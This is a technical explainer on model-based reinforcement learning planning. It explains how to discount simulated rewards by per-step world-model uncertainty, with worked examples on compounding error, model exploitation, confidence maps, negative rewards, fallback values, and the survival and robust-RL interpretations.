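# Discounting Simulated Plans by Per-Step Model Uncertainty

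## Why should an agent doubt its own simulations?

In model-based planning, a computer program called the agent simulates several courses of action and then acts on the one that scores best. Programmers can write an exact simulation of chess from its rules, but they usually cannot do this for a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen, so the agent has to learn the simulation from experience. A learned simulation tends to be accurate where the agent has had plenty of experience and unreliable elsewhere, but it produces predictions just as readily in both cases. One remedy is uncertainty discounting, in which the planner gives less weight to whatever follows a simulated step when the agent's experience provides less support for that step.

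### Planning with a learned model

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. At any moment the environment is in some state *s*; for a robot, this might be the positions and speeds of its joints and of the objects nearby. The agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward *r*. One such step, from a state through an action to the next state, is a transition. A rule for picking actions in each state is a policy, and the agent's goal, as Murphy (2024) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most work shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which gives the return:

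G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. The discount depends only on how far off the reward is, not on how reliable the prediction of that reward is.

A world model, in the narrow sense given in *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Given the current state and an action, it predicts the next state and reward. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Many recent world models predict a compact numerical code for a camera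 image (a "latent" state) without generating the image itself, but the problems below apply to them too.

To look more than one step ahead, the agent feeds the predicted state back into the world model along with the next planned action, and repeats. The resulting simulated trajectory is called a rollout, and its number of steps is the horizon. Because a rollout has to stop somewhere, many agents also learn a critic, v(s), which estimates the future return from state s. A plan's score is the discounted sum of its simulated rewards plus the critic's discounted value for the last simulated state.

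Agents use rollouts in two main ways, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls decision-time planning and background planning. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates to choose its next action. Liu and Liu (2025) describe a typical method in *Look Before Leap*. The agent simulates many rollouts of *k* steps from its current real state, finds the action sequence with the highest total, executes only the first action, and plans again from the state it actually reaches. In background planning, the agent simulates while it is not acting and trains its policy on the simulated transitions much as if they had happened.

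When an agent plans at decision time, a bad rollout leads to one bad action, after which the agent plans again from a real observation. This limits the damage unless the action was irreversible. In background training, the error goes into the policy and persists after the rollout ends. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, regard the build-up of such errors as a key bottleneck for the field. One common precaution, which Liu and Liu also describe, is to replace a few long rollouts with many short ones that start from states the agent has actually visited.

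### Compounding error

Developers usually train a world model on one-step error. They give it a real state and an action, then compare its prediction with the state that actually followed. During planning, though, the model's input from the second step onward is its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Liu and Liu point out that one-step training does not prepare the model for this.

A short argument, which *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) sets out, shows how fast the trouble can grow. Let eₖ be the distance, after *k* steps, between the simulated state and the state that the same actions would have produced in reality. Suppose that the model, starting from a real state, misses the next one by at most ε. Suppose also that when two inputs lie a distance *d* apart, the model's predictions for them lie at most L·*d* apart. Then

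eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε.

The first term is the error from earlier steps after another pass through the model, and the second is the error the new step adds. A rollout begins at a real state, so e₀ = 0, and after K steps the error is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

For a robot whose world model is off by at most 1 centimetre per step, the table gives the largest possible error, in centimetres, at three values of L.

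| Steps simulated | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20.0 | 186.7 |

All three models are equally accurate over one step. When L is below 1, small differences die out and the error levels off at 5 centimetres. When L is above 1, small differences grow, and the simulation may be nearly two metres off by step 20. These figures are upper bounds, and many rollouts do better because errors in different directions partly cancel.

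However, the bound is too optimistic in assuming that ε stays small wherever the rollout goes. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states the same inequality with L as a property of the real environment, which requires the model to be accurate at the simulated states. A rollout that has drifted may pass through states unlike anything in the training data, where there is no reason to assume ε is small.

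The reward predictor also works from simulated states, so errors in those states then affect the score. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a small one-step error in the state can produce an error in the predicted return that grows with the square of the horizon, whereas the error from the reward predictor's own inaccuracy grows only linearly. When L = 1, the state error is at most ε after one step, 2ε after two, and so on. If each reward's error is proportional to the state error, the total reward error is up to 55 times the one-step reward error over 10 steps and up to 210 times over 20 steps.

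### Model exploitation

A world model's prediction errors affect some candidate plans more than others, so they can change the ranking of the plans as well as their scores. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates how well it would turn out, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan favours both.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in which three options are all truly worth 0, and the error in each estimate averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three will average about 0.85. With 30 options, it will average around 2. A planner may compare hundreds of candidates, and if their errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 300 plans worth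 0 would look about 2.9 standard deviations better than it is. Candidates in a real search resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower.

The optimizer's curse is strongest when the true differences between plans are small compared with the errors in their scores. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The average disappointment is 0.85 when the spacing is zero, 0.54 when it is one standard deviation, and 0.07 when it is three. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%. A simulation error in the original paper had understated the curse, giving a disappointment of 0.22 at a spacing of one.

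An agent can overestimate its highest-scoring plan and still choose correctly. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomized experiments, distinguishes overestimating the winner from regret, the loss from having picked the wrong option. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the highest-scoring plan is still the best bet, but the agent should expect less from it than its score suggests. Unequal noise can change which plan the agent should choose. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins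 than the accurately labeled box holds. Marking down each label according to how noisy it is helps, but just removing the box marked 60 would not, because four other noisy boxes also have labels above 50.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this model exploitation, a planner's tendency to pick plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured it during a search. Their planner draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance from the goal, draws new candidates resembling those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They executed the current plan after every round, on 148 problems that require an agent to get through a door between two rooms. Success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, and to 28% when they extended the search to 60. The predicted distance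 kept falling throughout. At round 30 the planner failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved, and wherever they could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted distance.

That task was among the worst. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier, and in the other six it failed on 8% or less. Short horizons may also help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step limited exploitation.

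A better model can still rank policies incorrectly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that if the agent may choose among all possible policies, including ones that change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it gets the whole ranking right or either the model or reality rates all policies equally. The proof doesn't establish how often a given planner will encounter such a pair. The Tian experiment suggests that this frequency depends heavily on the task and on how long the planner searches.

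### Three kinds of uncertainty

A planner that discounts doubtful predictions has to distinguish three sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that more data cannot remove. A driver who has passed the same traffic light every morning for ten years knows that it is red about half the time, but still cannot tell whether it will be red tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. The same driver in an unfamiliar city has little idea how long it takes to cross the centre, but could learn this in a few trips. Model inadequacy is error that remains however much data there is, because the model or its inputs cannot represent the truth. A navigation app whose maps omit bridge heights will send a tall lorry under a low bridge, and thousands more trips by ordinary cars will only strengthen its prediction that the road is clear.

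The traffic light's randomness is no reason to distrust a simulation, because a world model can predict red and green with the right probabilities, and the average return over many rollouts is then correct. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason for distrust, because the prediction itself may be wrong and the planner may be choosing the plan because of that error. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty and try to keep only the environment's own randomness in their rollouts. Their equations also include a term for model bias, a consistent error in one direction, but they assume it is negligible in the region where they let the agent use the model. This is close to assuming that the model is adequate there, and the usual uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement among several models trained on the same data, depend on a similar assumption.

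Real failures come in more than one of these kinds. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that a world model predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp had missed. The researchers collected the planner's failed attempts, trained the world model further on them and retrained the planner. Such predictions became much rarer, and success on the harder problems rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another, so a good part of the error was epistemic. Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the two-room task to training data in which the recorded positions did not match the camera images. More recordings with the same fault would not have helped. The fault lay in the data rather than the model, but it affects a planner in the same way as the missing bridge heights, because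 the model is wrong and the amount of data does not reveal the error.

More data is the lasting fix for epistemic error, but the agent has to act before it has that data. Until then, it can weight simulated rewards by how far it can trust the steps that lead to them. Each simulated transition gets a doubt *u* between 0 and 1 and a step confidence *c*, for instance 1 − *u*. The carried confidence *C* is the product of the step confidences from the real starting state up to a given reward, and that reward is multiplied by *C*. If a plan's first two steps have confidence 0.95 and its third has 0.4, a reward that depends on all three counts for about 36% of its simulated value, while a reward that depends only on the first two counts for about 90%.

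## How does a per-step confidence discount change which plan wins?

A planner uses carried confidence by adding steps 2 to 4 below to the usual decision-time loop, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) calls model predictive control.

1. From the current real state s₀, simulate each candidate action sequence for H steps. This gives H rewards (r₀, r₁ and so on) and a final state s_H.
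2. Read the doubt uₖ of each transition, where transition k leads from state sₖ₋₁ to state sₖ.
3. Turn each doubt into a step confidence cₖ, for instance 1 − uₖ.
4. Multiply the step confidences along the rollout, starting from C₀ = 1, so that Cₖ = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ.
5. Score the candidate, with the sum running from k = 0 to H − 1: J = Σ γᵏ Cₖ rₖ + γᴴ C_H v(s_H).
6. Execute the first action of the highest-scoring candidate, observe the real state that follows, and start again from there with C₀ = 1.

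If every step confidence is 1, J equals the ordinary score. A doubtful transition makes every reward after it count for less, but doesn't affect earlier rewards. r₀ always counts in full because the agent earns it in a real state.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a system called LucidWM. It also tests a close variant in Crafter, a survival game, with the agent choosing among eight simulated futures at every step. Carried confidence changed the choice at 43% of steps but reduced deaths by only 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

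### Two plans

Suppose γ = 1 and there is no critic, so a plan's score is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its carried confidence. Plan A yields a reward of 1 at every step from 0 to 4, and each of its transitions has a doubt of 0.02. Plan B yields nothing before step 3, then 4 at each of steps 3 and 4. Its third transition, which leads to its first reward, has a doubt of 0.5, and its other transitions have a doubt of 0.02.

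| Step | A's reward | A's carried confidence | B's reward | B's carried confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.960 | 0 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.941 | 4 | 0.480 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.922 | 4 | 0.471 |
| Total without discount | 5 | | 8 | |
| Score J | 4.80 | | 3.80 | |

Plan B leads 8 to 5 before the discount, but plan A leads 4.80 to 3.80 after it, because A loses 4% of its total and B loses more than half. A stays ahead as long as the doubt for B's third transition is above about 0.37.

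The position of the doubt matters as well as its size. If the doubt of 0.5 fell on B's fourth transition instead of its third, the reward at step 3 would be discounted only slightly, and B would win 5.65 to 4.80. A doubtful transition after the last reward would not lower B's score.

Multiplying the confidences along the rollout also matters. *PLUME* (Kumar, Iba and colleagues, 2026) plans a robot hand's movements with a similar score that has no running product. It multiplies each simulated reward by exp(ℓ/λ), where ℓ is the estimated log-likelihood of that one transition and λ sets how sharply implausible transitions are discounted. If we weighted the rewards of the two plans above one transition at a time like this, B's reward at step 4 would count at 98%, although the agent can only collect it by getting through the doubtful third transition. B would win 5.92 to 4.92.

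This makes less difference if a bad transition leads to a strange state, because the transitions after it will probably look doubtful too. But a simulation can also make an impossible jump into a familiar state. For example, after the missed grasp in the cube-moving task, the world model may then simulate carrying the cube, which the robot has done many times. Only the grasp itself looks doubtful, but the running product applies that doubt to every later step that depends on it.

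### From doubt to confidence

The example used c = 1 − u. This formula requires a doubt between 0 and 1, and a doubt of 1 reduces the weight of everything after it to zero. Wen and colleagues use (1 − u)/(1 − 0.01) because 0.01 is the smallest doubt their model can output. Without this rescaling, the weight would still fall by 14% over a 15-step rollout through thoroughly familiar states.

Many uncertainty estimates have no upper limit. The spread among an ensemble's predictions might be 0.3 or 30, depending on the units, and 1 − u is negative whenever u exceeds 1. Two common alternatives, exp(−βu) and 1/(1 + λu), work for any u from zero upward, with β and λ setting how steeply confidence falls. A planner can also use a hard threshold, which gives full confidence up to some limit and none beyond it. The table applies these maps to the two plans, with β and λ both set to 1 and the threshold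 at 0.3.

| Map | Confidence at u = 0.02 | Confidence at u = 0.5 | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − u | 0.980 | 0.500 | 4.80 | 3.80 |
| exp(−u) | 0.980 | 0.607 | 4.81 | 4.62 |
| 1/(1 + u) | 0.980 | 0.667 | 4.81 | 5.08 |
| Threshold at 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The three smooth maps treat small uncertainties almost identically, and all of them give less confidence to the more uncertain transition. But plan B wins with 1/(1 + u), and plan A wins again, 4.63 to 3.63, when λ is set to 2. The choice of plan therefore depends on how much the map discounts a given uncertainty, as well as on whether it ranks the transitions correctly.

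The maps also differ in how they treat one large doubt compared with several small ones. Suppose one plan has a single doubt of 0.5 and another has five doubts of 0.1. Both end with a carried confidence of 0.61 under exp(−u), because multiplying the exponentials adds up the doubts. The map 1 − u penalizes the single large doubt more, leaving that plan at 0.50 and the other at 0.59. The map 1/(1 + u) penalizes the five small doubts more, leaving that plan at 0.62 and the other at 0.67. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer 1 − u if they worry mainly about one disastrous prediction, and 1/(1 + u) if they worry about slow drift.

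The reciprocal has some statistical motivation. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions from an ensemble of world models. It starts from the standard result that the best weighted average of noisy measurements weights each one in inverse proportion to its variance. The added 1 keeps the weight from growing without limit as σ approaches zero, and also makes it much less sensitive to σ. Inverse-variance weighting would give a prediction with σ = 0.1 four times the weight of one with σ = 0.2, whereas 1/(σ + 1) gives them 0.91 and 0.83. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/(1 + λu), where u is the ensemble's variance and λ adjusts the steepness.

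Both groups apply these weights to single simulated transitions during training and do not multiply them along a rollout. Some weighting functions suit training better than planning. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, use an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0.5, so even the most uncertain simulated transition keeps half its influence on training. If these weights were multiplied along a rollout, five such transitions would reduce the product to 3%.

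In *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) weight each simulated transition in training by a product of confidences that covers that transition and the ones after it. They first score the model on real transitions, giving a confidence of 0.5 to a transition whose error equals a running average of the median error. A neural network then learns to predict a sum of log confidences in which each later transition counts half as much as the one before it. The exponential of this sum gives a weight of roughly c₁ × c₂^0.5 × c₃^0.25 and so on, so a simulated transition counts for less if it leads somewhere the model predicts badly. They discard transitions with a weight of 0.01 or less, and they describe the weight as a ranking signal, not a calibrated probability.

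Hard thresholds are simple, but they ignore how uncertainty accumulates across steps. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) describes a planner that first keeps only the rollouts in which every step is below an uncertainty limit. If too few remain, it adds back those with the lowest total uncertainty. With a limit of 0.3, such a planner would keep a rollout with ten transitions at 0.29 and reject one with a single transition at 0.31. If each step's confidence is 1 − u, the kept rollout would have a carried confidence of 3% and the rejected one 69%. Pruning does have an advantage over multiplication because it works the same way whether a plan's rewards are positive or negative.

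### When rewards are negative

If the rewards in the example become penalties, plan A receives −1 at every step, and plan B receives −4 at each of steps 3 and 4. Without the discount, A is better, scoring −5 against B's −8. The agent's experience also supports A. But with the discount, A scores −4.80 and B scores −3.80, so the planner picks B even though it has the larger total penalty and is less certain.

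The cause is what the formula puts in place of the reward it removes. When the planner multiplies a reward by C, it is really computing

C × (simulated reward) + (1 − C) × 0.

A per-step confidence discount moves predicted rewards toward zero, so greater uncertainty can only lower a plan's score if all rewards are positive, and can only raise it if all are negative.

Negative scores are common in planning. A task that asks a robot to reach a goal quickly often gives a penalty of 1 for every step until it arrives, and the discount shrinks the penalties for the steps that follow a doubtful transition. The planner that Tian and colleagues studied minimizes the predicted distance from the goal, so distance also acts as a penalty. Multiplying that distance by the carried confidence would make doubtful plans look closer to the goal than they are. The same problem arises when only some rewards are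 negative. If the world model predicts a fall with a penalty of 100, and the carried confidence at that point is 0.1, the fall lowers the plan's score by only 10.

With the confidence discount, adding a constant to every reward can also change which plan wins. Without the discount, adding *b* to each of the five rewards raises both plans' totals by 5*b*, so their order stays the same. With it, each plan gains *b* times the sum of its carried confidences, which is 4.80*b* for A and 3.89*b* for B. In the version with costs, A overtakes B when *b* reaches about 1.1. Adding 1 to every reward still leaves B slightly ahead, 0.09 to 0, while adding 2 puts A ahead, 4.80 to 3.98.

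*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this result. Its discount responds to violations of limits, such as too much force on a joint, rather than to doubt about a model, but it is also a running product of per-step factors. The paper treats each factor as the probability of surviving that step and shows that a constant added to every reward contributes that constant times the overall probability of survival. In one of its tasks, a simulated human has to walk with little effort, and the reward is 1 minus the effort. The 1 makes violations lower the score. If the reward were minus the effort, each violation would shrink the later penalties and so improve the score.

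Researchers who use these products usually make the rewards non-negative first. Kumar and colleagues rescale theirs to between 0 and 1. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trains a four-legged robot with a product that shrinks after each violation. It assumes non-negative rewards and treats this as no loss of generality when rewards have a lower bound. *SoloParkour* (2024) adds a bonus of 0.5 at every step and sets any negative total to zero. Milosevic and colleagues add a positive constant in tasks with both positive and negative rewards.

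These fixes work, but the size of the constant becomes a hidden setting. Adding 4 to every reward in the example, the smallest constant that makes them all non-negative, gives A 14.41 and B 11.76. This is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and assuming that every step the discount removes would have had a reward of −4, since zero on the new scale is −4 on the old one. A larger constant assumes a worse reward for those steps. Adding 10 gives A a lead of 9.1 from its higher confidence alone, before counting the task's own rewards. The other fix, raising negative totals to zero, makes a slightly bad step equal to a terrible one.

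The problem comes from multiplying the rewards themselves by the confidence. Zhang and colleagues leave the simulated rewards unchanged and use the model's confidence to weight each transition's effect on training. Aghabozorgi and colleagues do the same, and they prove that positive weights of this kind don't change the ideal solution of the critic's training, whatever the sign of the rewards. A planner that scores plans by weighted rewards has no such guarantee.

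### Choosing the fallback value

A more direct repair is to state what the removed share of the future is worth. When the carried confidence falls from Cₖ₋₁ to Cₖ, the planner stops relying on a share Cₖ₋₁ − Cₖ of everything the simulation predicts from step k onward. It can give that share a fallback value fₖ, an estimate of the whole return from step k, and add it to the score:

J + Σ γᵏ (Cₖ₋₁ − Cₖ) fₖ, with the sum running from k = 1 to H.

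If γ = 1 and the fallback value is a constant *f*, the added terms add up to *f* times the total confidence lost. In the example, plan A loses 0.078 of confidence by step 4 and plan B loses 0.529.

Suppose that no step can lower a plan's total by more than 4. The two steps after B's doubtful transition can then lower it by at most 8, so −8 is a reasonable pessimistic value. Using it lowers A from −4.80 to −5.42 and B from −3.80 to −8.04. The well-supported plan, A, wins again, as it would with any fallback value below about −2.2. B ends up close to its undiscounted total of −8 because the simulation already predicts the worst case after the doubtful transition.

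Zero is the simplest fallback value, and it is safe when rewards cannot be negative. Wen and colleagues use it when selecting actions, to prevent plans the model cannot support from winning because of the critic's estimate. But zero can penalize doubt too heavily. If an agent can expect to earn about 100 from almost any state, a doubt of just 0.02 lowers a plan's score by about 2 points, which may be more than the real difference between two good plans.

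The critic gives a more realistic estimate, and Wen and colleagues use it as the fallback during training. With this fallback, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the order of the plans. If every reward rises by *b* and γ is below 1, a correctly retrained critic's estimate rises by *b*/(1 − γ) in every state, and every plan's score rises by the same amount.

The critic may repeat the simulation's mistake, because the planner evaluates it at the simulated state that follows the doubtful transition. If the model has wrongly attached the cube to the robot's arm, the critic will estimate the value of holding a cube. In the version with rewards, suppose the critic also predicts 8 from the state after B's third transition. Half of the simulation's 8 plus half of the critic's 8 is still 8, so the doubt has no effect on B's score. If the critic instead predicts 1, based on what the agent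 usually earns from similar states, B's score falls to about 4.5 and A wins.

Wen and colleagues show that lowering the confidence of a transition, which makes the planner rely more on the critic, tightens their bound on the error of the return only if the model's average one-step error after that transition exceeds (1 − γ) times the critic's largest error. With γ = 0.99 and a largest critic error of 10, the model's later errors must average more than 0.1 per step, measured in units of return. The comparison uses worst-case errors, so it can guide the trade-off, but a planner can't apply it directly as a rule.

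A pessimistic constant does not depend on the critic and works with rewards of either sign, but it has to be chosen by hand. The safest choice is the lowest return that could follow from any state. If the worst reward is −1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100 over an unlimited future. Such a low value can make uncertainty affect the score more than the task rewards do. With −100 in the version with negative rewards, A scores −12.57 and B scores −56.74. A still wins, but its four small uncertainties now lower its score by more than all its predicted negative rewards do. A planner with this setting would reject a plan with a better predicted return for being slightly less familiar. A limit that depends on the number of steps left, such as −4 per remaining step in the example, is less extreme and still prevents uncertainty from improving a plan's score by discounting its negative rewards.

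## What does the discounted score mean?

In the example with positive rewards, plan B earns 8 if the simulation is right, but its discounted score is 3.80, which is not a forecast of any particular outcome. Researchers have derived this kind of discount in several ways, each with its own assumption about what happens when a prediction fails. These assumptions determine when a planner can treat the score as a cautious estimate of the real return.

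### A process that may end at any step

Suppose a plan continues at transition k with probability cₖ and otherwise ends, after which the agent receives nothing more. The agent collects the reward rₖ only if the plan continues through the first k transitions, which happens with probability Cₖ = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ. The expected reward at step k is therefore Cₖrₖ, and summing these with the usual discount gives Σ γᵏCₖrₖ, the score J without its critic term. On this reading, plan B has a 47% chance of collecting both its rewards, a 1% chance of collecting only the first, and a 52% chance of collecting nothing, which gives an average of 3.80.

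The ordinary discount factor has the same interpretation. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic view that discounting by γ amounts to a 1 − γ chance that the task ends at each step. The chance of surviving a step is then γ times the step confidence. With γ = 0.99 and a step confidence of 0.98 throughout, that chance is 0.9702, and the average length of the process falls from 100 steps with γ alone to about 34.

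The survival reading makes J a lower bound on the real expected return if three conditions hold:

- Each cₖ is no higher than the real probability that prediction k is right, given that the earlier ones were.
- The simulated rewards are correct and non-negative as long as the simulated states are correct.
- The agent cannot earn less than zero after a prediction fails.

The real return is then at least the reward the agent collects before the first failure, and that reward is at least J in expectation. The first condition applies to the whole sequence, so confidences measured one step at a time satisfy it only if errors at different steps are nearly independent.

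However, real tasks rarely end when a prediction fails. A robot that misses the cube can try again, but the survival process gives the second attempt no value. The process also treats each prediction as either right or wrong. If the model's prediction of where the cube lands is off by a millimetre, the rest of the plan will probably still work, so a designer has to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

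### Halting in unfamiliar states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) builds a process of this kind into the world model itself. The setting is offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try actions out. The method divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. Known pairs follow the world model as usual. An unknown pair sends the simulation to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where the reward is −κ at every step.

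Each step confidence is therefore either 1 or 0, and the fallback value is −κ/(1 − γ). The main theorem in *MOReL* allows rewards from −κ to κ, so the value of HALT is the lowest possible return, like the safest pessimistic constant described earlier. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a final state with zero reward, so its method is the survival process with a hard threshold.

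To sort the pairs, Kidambi and colleagues train four world models on the same data, each with different starting weights and a different data order. For each pair, they measure the largest distance between any two of the predicted next states, and they call the pair unknown if this distance exceeds a tuned threshold.

The theorem limits how far a policy's value in the halting model can exceed its real value. If the agent knows the distribution of starting states, the excess is at most 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward and α is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in any known pair. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from −100 to 100. An α of 0.1% then allows an overestimate of about 20, and an α of 1% allows 198, almost the whole range. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the model is very accurate in the known region,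 and agreement among four models does not show that it is.

In the experiments, the return in the halting model tracked the real return during training and never substantially exceeded it, which is better than the bound requires. When Kidambi and colleagues trained policies in the same kind of world model without the halting rule, the results were respectable at first, but on three of the four simulated robots, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. They attribute this drop to the policies exploiting the model.

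Halting can also undervalue good policies. Under the theorem, the score may be too low by up to a further 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair. With the numbers above, a policy that reaches an unknown pair after 10 steps may be undervalued by up to 181 points, while one that takes at least 500 steps to reach one is undervalued by at most 1.3. The method therefore depends heavily on what the recorded data covers. On a simulated four-legged robot, the learned policy scored 3,663 when the data came from a partly trained policy and 1,001 when it came from random actions.

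### A worst case at every step

Robust reinforcement learning leads to a similar formula without assuming that the task ends. An imagined opponent, called nature, may change the transition probabilities within set limits, and the agent looks for the policy with the best return under the worst such change.

Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use limits known as the R-contamination set. With probability 1 − R the next state follows the model, and with probability R it follows any distribution that nature chooses. Nature does the most damage by always choosing the state with the lowest value. Wang and Zou minimize costs, so their formula has a maximum where the version for rewards has a minimum. For rewards, the value of an action is

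r + γ[(1 − R)·E V(s′) + R·min V],

where E V(s′) is the average value of the next state according to the model, and min V is the lowest value of any state.

If R is the same everywhere, planning against this opponent gives the same optimal policy as lowering the discount factor to γ(1 − R). *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) proves this for costs. The argument for rewards is below.

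1. Let m stand for min V under the optimal robust policy. It is a single number that does not depend on the current state or action.
2. The value of an action is then r + γRm + γ(1 − R)·E V(s′). This is the equation for an ordinary planning problem with discount γ(1 − R), in which every reward has the same amount, b = γRm, added to it.
3. In a task with no end, adding b to every reward raises the value of every state by b/(1 − γ(1 − R)), whatever the policy. It does not change which action is best.
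4. Removing b therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and what remains is the original problem with discount γ(1 − R).

Wang and colleagues present this result as evidence that the R-contamination set has limited use. A designer who applies a constant R could get the same policy by planning over a shorter horizon.

A planner that discounts doubtful steps needs an R that varies with the state and action. The argument then fails at step 2, because the added term γR(s, a)·m is larger for some actions than for others. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two actions both have an immediate reward of zero. The safe action has R = 0 and leads to a state worth 60. The doubtful action has R = 0.5 and leads, according to the model, to a state worth 80. Under the confidence discount, with c = 1 − R, the safe action is worth 54 and the doubtful action is worth 36. The robust value of the doubtful action depends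 on the worst state.

| Value of the worst state | Safe action | Doubtful action, robust | Doubtful action, confidence discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 58.5 | 36 |
| 0 | 54 | 36 | 36 |
| −50 | 54 | 13.5 | 36 |

The two formulas agree only when the worst state is worth zero. If even the worst state is worth 50, the discount is more pessimistic than the worst case and ranks the better action lower. If the worst state is worth −50, the discount is too optimistic. It still ranks the safe action first here, but if the safe action led to a state worth 30, that action's value would be 27, and the discount would rank the doubtful action above it, even though the doubtful action's robust value is only 13.5.

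Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, assume that rewards are non-negative and that every environment has a fail-state with zero reward that the agent can never leave. The worst value is therefore zero, and the value of an action reduces to r + γ(1 − R)·E V(s′). They use a single constant R, but when min V is zero the added term disappears even if R varies by state and action. Setting c = 1 − R(s, a) and applying the formula repeatedly gives the product of step confidences. The worst-case transition sends the agent to the fail-state, so the robust and survival readings describe the same process.

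They tested the constant version on a simulated car race with limits on driving slowly and driving near the edge of the track. They trained policies with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, and evaluated all of them at 0.95. The two lower factors correspond to an R of about 2.6% and 5.3%. When they changed the car's power, inertia, braking or steering, the policies trained with lower factors kept within the limits more often. For some changes in steering, those policies also earned more reward. The experiment covered only one task with three random seeds, and it did not test doubts that vary from step to step.

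The robust reading also gives a lower bound. If the real transition probabilities lie within the set, the policy's real value is at least its robust value. Being within the set requires every possible next state to have a real probability of at least 1 − R times the model's probability for it. A model that predicts one exact position for the cube fails this test if the cube almost always lands a millimetre away, even though the error hardly matters. The set also includes changes that could hardly happen. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to an arbitrary one. In their example of a grid with a cliff, the standard formula counts a possible fall even for squares far from the edge, and it adds almost the same amount to every update.

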